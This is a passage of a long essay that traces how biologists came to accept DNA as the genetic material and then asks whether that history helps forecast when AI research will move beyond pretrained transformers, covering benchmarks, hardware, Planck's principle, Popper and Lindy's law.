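Bearn favours a sociological explanation for why the later experiment persuaded more people. Many leading geneticists belonged to the "phage group" around Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who trusted evidence from the organism they studied and had little interest in biochemistry. Delbrück heard of Avery's result in 1943, before it was published, but thought it hardly mattered if the gene was "some goddamn other macromolecule" instead of a protein. Luria later admitted that the group had been blocked in its thinking about biochemistry. Not all historians accept this account. Robert Olby denied that the group as a whole took up DNA in 1952, and McCarty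 believed that Hershey and Chase's result would not have had the effect it did without the pneumococcal evidence.

Stegenga attributes the difference to what people had learned in between. Hershey and Chase also provided a second method, and when two methods agree, a flaw in one of them is less likely to have produced the result. Stray protein could have misled both methods, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. But a critic now had to suppose that undetected protein was at work in two unrelated systems, which was harder to believe. Timing probably helped too, since Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA only seven months later.

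### What the double helix added

In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick built a model of DNA that fitted existing evidence, without doing new experiments on DNA themselves. Some of the evidence was the X-ray work of Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins. The rest came from the chemist Erwin Chargaff, who had turned to DNA after reading Avery's paper. He found that the proportions of the bases varied between species, which refuted the tetranucleotide hypothesis, but that the amount of adenine always roughly equalled that of thymine, and the amount of guanine that of cytosine. In Watson and Crick's model, two strands wind around each other, and each adenine pairs with a thymine and each guanine with a cytosine.

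The double helix model removed the main reason for thinking that genes could not be made of DNA, though it did not prove that they were. The bases could follow one another in any order along a strand, so DNA could carry as much information as a protein. The sequence of bases on each strand also determined the sequence on the other, which suggested how a gene could be copied.

Bearn dates the paradigm change, in Kuhn's sense, to Watson and Crick's work, nine years after Avery's discovery. Avery had solved a puzzle that Griffith had set, but few biologists modelled their own research on the solution. Watson and Crick gave them an example of how to ask genetic questions about molecules, which attracted even physicists to the field.

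### Was there a delay?

Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist from the phage group, argued in 1972 that Avery's discovery was premature. He defined a premature discovery as one whose implications cannot be connected to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. Stent said geneticists knew of Avery's work but could do nothing with it as long as they thought DNA was monotonous.

Bearn objects that almost any surprising result would fit the definition, and that narrowing it to results nobody followed up would leave it explaining nothing. Bearn also points out that several geneticists did make the connection. In 1945 Sewell Wright wrote that the results suggested the isolation and transfer of a gene. In 1947 André Boivin, who reported similar transformations in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, said outright that each gene consisted of a particular DNA. The geneticist Hermann Muller also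 thought Avery might have isolated genes, but partly because Mirsky had convinced him that the material contained protein. Bearn suggests that the discovery was premature in a practical sense, because those who accepted it did not know what to do next. McCarty himself left in 1946 to study another bacterium.

Stegenga attributes the slow acceptance to a changing evidential context, meaning the other knowledge people needed to interpret the result. In 1944 it was not clear that a fact about pneumococci had anything to do with genes. Two years earlier, according to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*, the biologist Julian Huxley had left bacteria out of his synthesis of genetics and evolution because "they have no genes". The obstacles then disappeared over several years. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria exchange genes. By 1951 Chargaff had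 refuted the tetranucleotide hypothesis. That year Hotchkiss used DNA to transfer penicillin resistance, a trait unrelated to the capsule, as the review *Biological puzzles solved by using Streptococcus pneumoniae* notes. Hershey and Chase's experiment followed in 1952. Mirsky, who had been a doubter, cited Avery's work in 1956 as evidence for the specificity of DNA, and in 1968 he wrote that it had been conclusive. On Stegenga's account, the early doubters were justified, and the field took as long to correct itself as it took to collect the missing evidence.

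Other historians deny that there was a delay. Ute Deichmann argued in 2004 that scientists in several disciplines appreciated the paper immediately, and Stegenga's own count shows that it received over 300 citations between 1945 and 1954. Cobb says scores of researchers soon accepted that genes were DNA. Stegenga replies that many people who cited the paper avoided saying what it meant. At a major conference in 1946, Hershey referred to the transmission of "genetic material" without naming the molecule, and another member of the phage group called the substance a nucleoprotein. When the Royal Society gave Avery its Copley Medal in 1945, it cited his work on immunity and did not mention DNA. The Nobel committee preferred to wait, and Avery died in 1955 without the prize.

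These historians disagree partly because they are dating different events. Specialists heard of the discovery almost at once. A few accepted it within three years, and most did during the 1950s. Leading genetics textbooks still described genes as proteins or nucleoproteins into the early 1960s. The adoption lag was therefore anywhere from almost nothing to more than fifteen years, depending on the event chosen.

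Stegenga's account is the most useful for forecasting because the missing evidence could be identified in 1944, even though nobody knew when it would arrive. Stent's idea can be used the same way, by asking which steps still separate a finding from accepted knowledge. The explanation that the war distracted everyone is less convincing. As Stegenga points out, if the war reduced praise, it should have reduced criticism too, but critics like Mirsky were still heard.

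### If Avery had died in 1934

Avery had a thyroid operation in 1934. Cobb imagines that Avery had died during it and asks how biologists would then have found out what genes are made of. Griffith died during the Second World War, as did Fred Neufeld, who had studied transformation in Berlin. Neither had tried to identify the substance that caused transformation.

Cobb describes four possible routes. In the first, someone else does the same kind of work. Avery's brother Roy, a microbiologist, or Avery's flatmate and colleague Alphonse Dochez might have continued it on much the same schedule. Otherwise a phage researcher would eventually have done something like Hershey and Chase's experiment, but it would have needed cleaner results, because nobody would have been expecting DNA. In the second route, the structure of DNA is discovered first. The crystallographer William Astbury, whose student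 Florence Bell had made early X-ray images of DNA, might have found the double helix while studying how chromosomes hold together. Without Avery's evidence, Cobb thinks, biologists could have admired the structure and still assumed that its bases just repeated. They might not have discovered their mistake until chemists learned to read the sequence of bases in the 1960s and 1970s.

In the third route, biologists work backwards from how cells make proteins. Once they knew that RNA carried information in the order of its bases, they would have asked why DNA could not do the same. In the last route, someone weighs the existing facts. Daniel Mazia pointed out in 1950 that every ordinary cell of a species should contain the same amount of genetic material, and eggs and sperm half as much. No known protein met this test, but DNA did.

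Cobb concludes that someone would inevitably have made the discovery, but probably by a slower and more complicated path. His essay is openly speculative, and he says he wrote it mainly to provoke and entertain. Still, it helps a forecaster separate whether a discovery will be made from when. No one person was essential to discovering that genes are made of DNA, because it was true and many people wanted to know. But the date depended heavily on one small laboratory, and could have moved by years if a single operation had gone badly.

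### A surprise that the field absorbed, and a dispute that it did not settle

Some surprising findings seem to end a paradigm but do not. In 1958 Crick proposed the central dogma of molecular biology, which says that information cannot get out of a protein once it has got in. Many biologists learned a simpler version, in which DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein. Howard Temin, who studied a virus that causes tumours in chickens, came to doubt the simpler version. The virus's genes are made of RNA, yet a drug that stops cells from copying DNA into RNA also stopped the virus from multiplying. In 1964 Temin proposed that the virus copies its RNA into DNA when it infects a cell, but few colleagues believed him.

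In 1970 Temin and Satoshi Mizutani, and independently David Baltimore, added radioactive building blocks of DNA to purified virus particles. The particles assembled them into DNA, but far less well if the experimenters first destroyed the RNA. This showed that the particles contained an enzyme, now called reverse transcriptase, that uses RNA as a template for DNA. Crick replied within weeks that the central dogma had never ruled this out. Temin and Baltimore shared a Nobel Prize in 1975, and laboratories began to use the enzyme as a tool. The anomaly led biologists to extend their paradigm. They accepted Temin's idea almost immediately once the evidence came, six years after he proposed it, because they already had the concepts and techniques to make sense of it.

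Biologists have argued over "junk DNA" for more than fifty years. Less than 2% of human DNA codes for protein. In 1972 the geneticist Susumu Ohno argued that most of the rest was junk, with no function. One reason to believe this is that the amount of DNA an organism has is a poor guide to its complexity. An onion has about five times as much as a human. In 2012 a project called ENCODE reported biochemical functions for 80% of the human genome, and newspapers reported that the idea of junk DNA had been disproved. Dan Graur and colleagues objected in 2013 that DNA can bind a protein, or serve as a template for RNA, without doing the organism any good. They would count a stretch as functional only if natural selection was preserving it. By that standard, Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 8.2% of the genome was functional. More data could not settle the argument, because the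 two sides were measuring different things. Without an agreed definition of function, we still could not score a forecast made in 1972 of when biologists would abandon the idea of junk DNA.

### What an observer could have forecast

Suppose someone had asked, on three different dates, for the probability that biologists would accept DNA as the genetic material by the end of 1955.

In 1935 a careful observer would have put the probability very low, perhaps at 3%. Griffith's result was seven years old and Alloway's three, but hardly anyone connected them with genes. Geneticists also had no sense of the crisis that Kuhn described, since they were making good progress without knowing what genes were. Reading the journals more closely would not have helped, because, as Stegenga notes, Avery's group published nothing on transformation between 1933 and 1944, and for about three of those years did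 no work on it. A visitor to the laboratory would have had a slight advantage, since Avery suggested in 1936, according to notes that Hotchkiss kept, that the transforming agent might be a nucleic acid.

By 1944 the published evidence was strong, but so were the reasons for doubt. Willstätter's mistake was a discouraging precedent, the tetranucleotide hypothesis still stood, and many people did not believe that bacteria had genes. The observer could have defended a probability of about 30% and listed what would change people's minds: genes in bacteria, variation in DNA, transformation of other traits, and confirmation by a different method. All four arrived between two and eight years later. A forecast that acceptance would take five to fifteen years would have been right but too vague for most purposes.

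In 1950 the first two items were in place or nearly so, and Mazia had shown that the quantities of DNA in cells were right for genetic material. But Mirsky was unconvinced, biologists had not widely accepted Boivin's results from *E. coli*, and Hotchkiss had not published the 0.02% limit. A reasonable forecast would have given a paradigm change about a 65% chance, with the most likely date within five years.

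These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the resolution criteria. The answer is probably yes if the views of active researchers decide the question, since Stegenga dates the change to the mid-1950s, but it is no if textbooks decide it. The table gives the Brier score in each case (lower is better).

| Date of forecast | Probability | Score if researchers decide | Score if textbooks decide |
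|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| 1944 | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1950 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The forecasts improve under the first standard as evidence accumulates, but under the second, the observer who knew least scores best and the one who knew most scores worst.

All three observers also have the benefit of hindsight, because someone who knows the outcome can tell which papers to read. In 1944 Stanley's work on viruses looked at least as important as Avery's, and it pointed to protein as the genetic material. Even the observer of 1950, who could have predicted to within a few years when DNA would be accepted, could not have foreseen what would follow from it. Crick later called it "arrant nonsense" to claim to have known from the outset how much the structure of DNA would matter.

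## Whether the lesson carries over to AI research

Biologists gave up the protein theory of the gene because it was false and their experiments eventually showed this. AI's leading idea is that a large enough pretrained transformer, with some further training, will reach general intelligence. People who think this idea is wrong, or at least incomplete, might expect AI researchers to discard it too, on the grounds that scientists find and discard their errors.

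Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI's leading idea is wrong, compares the field unfavorably with psychology, medicine and particle physics. In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he credited psychologists and medical researchers with facing up to their replication crisis, the discovery that many published results did not hold up when others repeated the work. He said machine learning still mostly had a culture of publishing "the one run that looks really impressive". OpenAI had not disclosed what else it tried when it built its language model GPT-3, and outsiders could not repeat the work. If Marcus is right, AI lacks some of the habits that let other sciences correct themselves, so a wrong idea could last longer in AI.

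### Why no date follows

Suppose that sciences do always discard wrong ideas and that AI's leading idea is wrong. The conclusion still has no time limit. If the chance of a paradigm shift in any one year is p, the chance that it has happened within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If p, the yearly chance of a shift, is 20%, the chance of a shift within ten years is 89%, and it passes 50% after about three years. If p is 1%, the ten-year chance is 10%, and it takes 69 years to reach 50%. A shift is certain in the long run in both cases, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one value of p to the other.

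"Wrong or incomplete" also covers two different situations. Researchers usually keep an incomplete idea and add to it, as biologists did when they found an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a 2026 conversation, Marcus says the field is already moving away from pure scaling. Companies now surround their language models with a "harness" of ordinary software, such as loops, conditional rules and programs that run Python code, and Marcus counts this as a return to symbolic AI. But the model inside the harness is still a large pretrained transformer, so the change extends the current paradigm. A forecaster could therefore accept all of Marcus's criticisms and still expect no paradigm shift.

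Fields can also discard ideas that later turn out to be good. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, could not solve a class of simple problems. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) recounts that interest in neural networks did not recover until the late 1980s, when researchers showed that the proof did not apply to networks with additional layers. Researchers lost interest again around 2000, because the networks were hard to train and other methods performed equally well. Someone who trusted the field's self-correction in 1975 or 2005 would have concluded that neural networks were a mistake.

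### A fact about nature and a method that works

Genes were made of DNA whether or not biologists believed it, so good experiments kept giving results that the protein theory could not easily explain. A method like the transformer is not true or false in that sense. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for criticizing pure scaling, told Koch and Peterson that "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering." The transformer works to some degree, and researchers can improve it or add to it. When it fails, they learn that it has limits, but not that a better method exists.

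A method is hard to prove wrong when people disagree about what it should achieve. Both sides of the argument over deep learning have used the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them somewhere else. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun replied that anyone who kept to methods with a good theory, and ignored methods that worked better, was like the man in the joke. In the 2021 interview Marcus used the joke against LeCun's side. He called the transformer the most powerful streetlight anyone had ever built, but said the answer did not seem to be there. Avery and Mirsky agreed that they were looking for the substance that transformed the bacteria, but LeCun was defending methods that perform well, while Marcus wanted a system that understands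 the world, so no single experiment could have settled which of them was right.

The leading idea includes one factual claim, that scaling will be enough. That claim is hard to refute because its supporters can always reply that the next model will be larger. Chollet expected researchers to explore new directions once the current approach had "run out of steam", but added that a few billion dollars more would always buy some improvement. On his account, the date of that shift depends partly on how long investors keep paying. He also thought that returns had been diminishing for years, because the largest training runs had become 100 times more expensive while the models were perhaps twice as good. He said this in an interview before 2026, when, by METR's calculation, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster.

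Marcus thinks AI is stuck in something like a local minimum, which would explain how a field could stay with a poor method even though everyone in it is making progress. A walker who is looking for the lowest point in a landscape, and only steps downhill, will stop at the bottom of the first valley even if there is a deeper one over the ridge. If AI is in such a valley, every small departure from the transformer makes results worse, and researchers have no sign that a better method exists until someone accepts worse results for long enough to cross the ridge. Avery's successors did not face this problem, because each improvement in purification strengthened the case for DNA. Transformers have improved so much since 2021 that AI was plainly not at the bottom of its valley when Marcus said this, though it is still unknown whether a deeper valley exists.

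In one respect, a method is easier to replace than a theory. Mirsky could doubt Avery's result for years with little harm to himself, but a company that ignored a clearly better method would lose customers to one that adopted it.

### A decisive experiment and a benchmark score

For the field's first thirty years, AI researchers had no reliable way to settle disputes. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the field's history and read its archives. They describe 1956 to the mid-1980s as a period of rival schools that could not agree on what a good theory of intelligence should explain. The main American funder, the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied on the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration,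 and nervousness" of the researchers presenting it. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) also remembered this "patient money" and said that a demonstration counted as a success if no machine had done such a thing before.

DARPA changed the system after 1985, when one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed making research groups compete. Each group would build a program for the same task, such as transcribing speech, and DARPA would test the programs on recordings no group had seen. The group whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every group had to share its methods. This was the start of modern benchmarking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the four parts of a benchmark: a quantity to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard.

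The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. A team at Carnegie Mellon University used hand-written rules, and the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which works out the most probable words from statistics about sounds. The statistical model won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams competing, it won easily. These two contests did more to settle the question of rules versus statistics than twenty years of argument had. Statistical models of this kind had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

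A benchmark had a similar effect in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet identified objects in photographs from a large collection called ImageNet with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. The result surprised most machine-learning researchers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that they had widely regarded deep networks as inelegant and thought they required too much computation. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma attached to deep learning. He thinks the community might have taken many more years to accept it without a striking result on a benchmark that everyone understood. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013. Most biologists took about a decade to accept Avery's conclusion. AI researchers can change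 their minds faster than that, provided the new method wins by a wide margin on a test they trust.

The margin has to be wide because small differences in score mean little. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should value ideas above leaderboard results, cites evidence that a method's rank often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. Chance variation between training runs can also exceed the improvement researchers report.

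Koch and Peterson argue that the system that made deep learning's victory clear now makes it hard for any rival to emerge. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were about equally accurate but had different strengths, such as being easier to interpret or having mathematical guarantees. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so researchers could see which methods learned well from little data. Tables that report only accuracy have since largely replaced these graphs. Deep learning does well in such tables because researchers can reliably raise its accuracy by enlarging the network and the dataset. A researcher who needs a top score to publish is safest starting from the best existing model and improving it slightly. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows only one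 very productive crop.

To measure the change, they searched for keywords related to five approaches in 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They then estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each approach. From 2013 the rate for deep learning rose sharply, while the rates for the others stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing quickly, the other approaches made up a shrinking share of it.

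The counts show that the field narrowed, but not why. Perhaps deep learning was better, and researchers were right to switch to it. Koch and Peterson's history also suggests that benchmarks alone do not create a monoculture, because researchers competed on benchmarks for 25 years while using many different methods. The variety disappeared only when new hardware and large datasets gave one method an advantage. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, reports that Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks only in part. Although researchers neglected alternatives, Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture brought AI closer to the field's original goal of general intelligence.

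Even so, their argument matters for timing. A new method that learned from a hundredth of the data but scored lower at first would have trouble getting published or funded. Once it topped the leaderboards, it would spread very quickly. Benchmarks therefore probably delay a new method's first frontier use, then speed up its rise to dominance. If so, forecasters would get little warning from leaderboards.

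### Cheap experiments and expensive hardware

Avery's discovery came from a small laboratory, and Hershey and Chase used a kitchen blender. Any well-equipped biology department that doubted their results could repeat the experiments. Testing a rival to the transformer at full scale costs far more. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate that training even Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, would cost one to two million dollars, which they considered far more than academics could afford. They also report that the American government spent over 6 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least 20 billion. A few companies therefore decide which alternatives get tested at full scale. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that companies prefer to add data and computation because, although the improvement may shrink, "at least you are guaranteed"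 one, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

The available hardware also affects which ideas look good. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were first held back by this effect and later helped by it. In 1989 LeCun built LeNet, an image-recognition network with three hidden layers (layers between input and output) and about 10,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet had nearly the same design, but with eight hidden layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. The main changes were in the available hardware and data. Graphics processors, developed for video games, could do a neural network's many simple calculations at the same time, and ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled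 pictures for training.

During those 23 years, the merits of LeNet's design gave almost no indication of when it would succeed. The price of parallel computing might have been a better predictor than the debate about neural networks.

The transformer may also have won because it fit the available hardware. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation that standard attention requires, while a recurrent network's only doubles. But during training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits graphics processors, and a recurrent network has to process them in order. On different chips, recurrent networks might have won. Hooker, like Rush, also warned that specialized chips would make alternatives harder to try. Molecular biology had no close equivalent, since no piece of equipment gave the protein theory a similar advantage.

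The transformer still might not last for decades, since many possible successors would run on existing chips. But the small number of companies makes the date of its replacement harder to predict, because one executive's decision to fund an unusual project could move it by years, much as one thyroid operation could have changed the date of Avery's discovery.

### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents change their minds. If he was right, forecasters could use the ages of a field's leaders to estimate when its paradigm will shift.

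Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this effect in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite researchers, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly. A computer program took each paper these scientists had published as laboratory heads in their last five years of life and found other papers on closely related topics. Each resulting group counted as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields that had lost an elite researcher.

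Research in a subfield might slow down or speed up for reasons unrelated to a death. The economists therefore compared these subfields with 31,142 others, built in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. They matched the original papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the stars by age. They then used a method called difference in differences:

effect = (change after the death in subfields that lost a star) − (change over the same years in matched subfields)

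Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in research funding, cancels out.

After a star's death, the star's former co-authors published less in the subfield, while everyone else published more. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many came from newcomers to the subfield. The stars had apparently not used their power over grants or journals to keep newcomers out, and fewer than one in a hundred sat on the government panels that review grant applications. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to discourage outsiders.

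This is good evidence that prominent scientists affect what other people work on, but the effect is modest and was found in normal science. Azoulay and colleagues chose biomedicine partly because it had worked within one framework since the rise of molecular biology. They note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept a paradigm shift. They also warn against applying their results to "big science", in which costly equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. The development of leading AI systems fits that description fairly well.

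AI's own history does not fit Planck's principle either. Deep learning became dominant within a few years of AlexNet, too fast for a generation of opponents to have died or retired. Most of them changed their minds, as Mirsky eventually did about DNA. One of the economists' more tentative findings was that outsiders were slower to enter a subfield after a star's death when the subfield had settled on a narrow set of techniques or ideas. That may still apply to AI, which has settled on such a set as of 2026, so the departure of a few famous researchers would probably not be enough to open the field to outsiders.

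### Popper's argument that nobody can predict new knowledge

Even a perfect historical parallel would not help if new ideas are unpredictable in principle, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Since the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, nobody can predict the course of history either, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought this held for any scientific predictor, whether a human or a calculating machine.

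Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict.

But a forecaster can predict that a change will come without describing what will replace the present method. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted, without inventing anything, that within fifty years people would have a better way to move heavy loads than dragging them. Forecasters can likewise estimate when most leading AI systems will stop being pretrained transformers without specifying what will replace them. Popper allowed for some forecasts of this general kind. He said that his argument did not rule out every social prediction, and that economists, for example, could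 still predict what would happen under given conditions.

The argument is also weaker if someone has already published the next paradigm's central idea, because the forecast is then mostly about adoption. Some difficulty remains, because finding out that a published design works far better at a larger scale can be as much a discovery as the design itself. By 1990 anyone could read how LeNet worked, but nobody knew that a version with 6,000 times as many adjustable numbers would beat every other method.

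Popper's argument matters most for predicting the date, because how long a change takes depends on what the change is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the next paradigm will run on existing chips and become dominant two years after its first success, and a 30% chance that it will need new hardware and take ten years. The average delay is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 years, but the actual delay would be either two or ten years. An honest forecast would give both possibilities with their probabilities, which the forecaster would have to choose without knowing what the new method is.

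## Estimating a date from AI's own past shifts

Even without knowing what will replace the transformer, a forecaster can count how often AI researchers have changed their dominant paradigm. This count gives a base rate, the frequency of an event in a reference class. The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The result depends heavily on which changes the forecaster counts, and histories of AI list different ones.

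### Seventy years of approaches

In the late 1950s and 1960s, most AI researchers wrote symbolic programs, which used fixed rules to search through possibilities. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, looked ahead through possible moves. Dhar thinks researchers learned a lot about search from such programs but little about intelligence, because problems like medical diagnosis also require knowledge of the world.

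Expert systems supplied that knowledge from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists, wrote the specialists' knowledge down as "if/then" rules, and built an inference engine, a program that chose which rules to apply to a case. Mycin diagnosed blood diseases, and other systems helped people plan their taxes, prospect for minerals or configure computers. But collecting the rules for one system could take years or decades, the rules worked poorly when information was uncertain, and the systems became fragile as they grew.

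From the late 1980s, researchers turned to statistical learning, in which a program finds the rules itself. To predict pneumonia, for example, a program compared the records of patients with and without the disease and adjusted a model to minimize its errors. People still had to reduce raw data, such as an MRI scan, to features the program could use, such as "inflammation". After about 2010, deep learning removed much of this work, because networks with many layers found useful features in raw images, sound and text. But each network usually learned a single task, and a pneumonia model trained at one hospital might not work at another. Dhar considers the latest shift to be the move to pretrained models such as GPT-3, released in 2020, which learn from all kinds of text and can do many tasks.

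On this account, each new paradigm succeeded by getting around the main obstacle to the old one. That may help a forecaster guess what the next paradigm will be good at, but it is little help in estimating the date. Expert systems, for example, were dominant for about twenty years even though collecting their rules was laborious. Dhar has no doubt that today's paradigm will also be replaced, perhaps because people cannot trust systems they don't understand, but he doesn't say when.

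Scott Alexander's list, in the Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms, is quite different. Besides the advances of the 1950s, 2010, 2017 and 2024, it includes networks with several layers (1967) and chatbots trained on human feedback (2022). Alexander is tracing the advances that led to today's chatbots, so the list leaves out expert systems, even though they were once dominant.

| Shift to | Rough date | Obstacle it removed | Dhar's list | Alexander's list |
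|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Late 1960s | Search programs had little knowledge of the world | Yes | No |
| Statistical learning | Late 1980s | People had to write the rules | Yes | No |
| Deep learning | 2010–2012 | People had to choose the features | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrained transformers | 2017–2020 | Each model learned one task | Yes, dated by pretrained models | Yes, dated by the transformer |

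Dhar records two shifts between 1967 and 2010, and Alexander records none. Neither is wrong, because Dhar lists the approaches that most researchers used, while Alexander lists the advances that mattered later. Dhar's list is more useful for forecasting when a new paradigm will become dominant, because it shows which approaches were dominant in the past.

A third list comes from an MIT Technology Review article, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), which tracked the words in 25 years of abstracts. Words such as "logic" and "rule" had declined, while "data" and "network" had become more common. From this and an interview with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, Hao concluded that a different technique had dominated in essentially every decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in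 the 1980s, Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilities) in the 1990s, support vector machines (which separate data into classes) in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Dhar would count Bayesian networks and support vector machines as one paradigm, statistical learning.

### How long adoption took

These lists all mix dates of invention with dates of success, which can be decades apart. The gap was longest for convolutional networks, at 23 years from LeNet to AlexNet. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the LSTM, a recurrent network, in 1997, but it did not become standard in language processing until the mid-2010s. Attention spread faster. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added it to a recurrent translation network in 2014, and the transformer, introduced three years later, used attention without recurrence.

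*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) measured how quickly these methods took over. The researchers used a language model to classify 39,116 papers on language processing from 2013 to 2022 by architecture, based on their titles and abstracts. Recurrent networks peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from 0 to 47%. In computer vision, deep convolutional networks rose from 0 to 79% between 2010 and 2019.

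| Method | First described | Sign of wide use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | AlexNet's win in 2012; 79% of vision papers in 2019 | 23 to 30 years |
| LSTMs | 1997 | Peak of recurrent networks in 2016 | 19 years |
| Attention | 2014 | Transformers in 47% of language papers in 2022 | 8 years |
| Transformers | 2017 | The same | 5 years |

These figures depend on the threshold for dominance. If dominance required more than half of all papers, transformers would not have been dominant in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The abstracts probably understate transformers' share, because authors do not always name a widely used architecture.

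The lags shortened from more than twenty years to about five, but there are too few cases to show that the next will be shorter still. All of them are also methods that succeeded, so their average makes adoption look faster than it is for a typical promising idea. *What comes after transformers* (Schneider, 2024) surveys many methods that have not succeeded. Capsule networks, in which each unit outputs a list of numbers instead of a single one, date from 2011. They did well on simple image sets but never came close to the best results on ImageNet. Spiking networks, whose units send signals at irregular times as nerve cells do, have not matched the best results either, after more than 25 years of research. Either method could still succeed, but the lag would then be at least 15 years for capsule networks and 25 for spiking networks. Mixtures of experts had a similarly long lag. They date from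 well before 2000, but developers of leading models adopted them only recently, when they needed to save computation.

### Lindy's law and Alexander's estimate

Alexander's estimate needs only the date of the last shift. It uses Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after a New York delicatessen. Alexander explains it with geysers in another May 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A walker who knows nothing about geysers finds one with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the walker would have to have arrived almost at the end of an enormous wait. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

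The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the usual derivation in 1993. Suppose a paradigm has lasted a years so far and will last L years in total. If today is a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has passed, a/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The paradigm will last at least t more years if L is at least a + t, which means that a/L is at most a/(a + t). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of a/(a + t) of falling below a/(a + t). Therefore

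P(lasts at least t more years) = a / (a + t)

and the chance that it ends within t years is t/(a + t). This chance reaches one half when t equals a, and one quarter when t is a third of a.

In 2026 the transformer is nine years old, so Alexander's median estimate for the next advance of that size is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Deep learning, dated to 2010, is 16 years old, so the median for an equally large advance is 16 more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within 5⅓, which Alexander rounds to five. The post answers people who think artificial general intelligence is far off because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander argues that even they should give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, and that people who expect language models to be enough think general intelligence will take about that long.

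The same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer goes unmatched for more than 27 years, and anyone who quotes its figure for three years should accept this one too.

Gott's argument treats the present as a random moment, which many people find suspicious. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a derivation that does not need this. Suppose a paradigm has the same chance k of ending in every year, but nobody knows k, and every value from 0 up to some maximum K seems equally likely. For a known k, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the values of k gives

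S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

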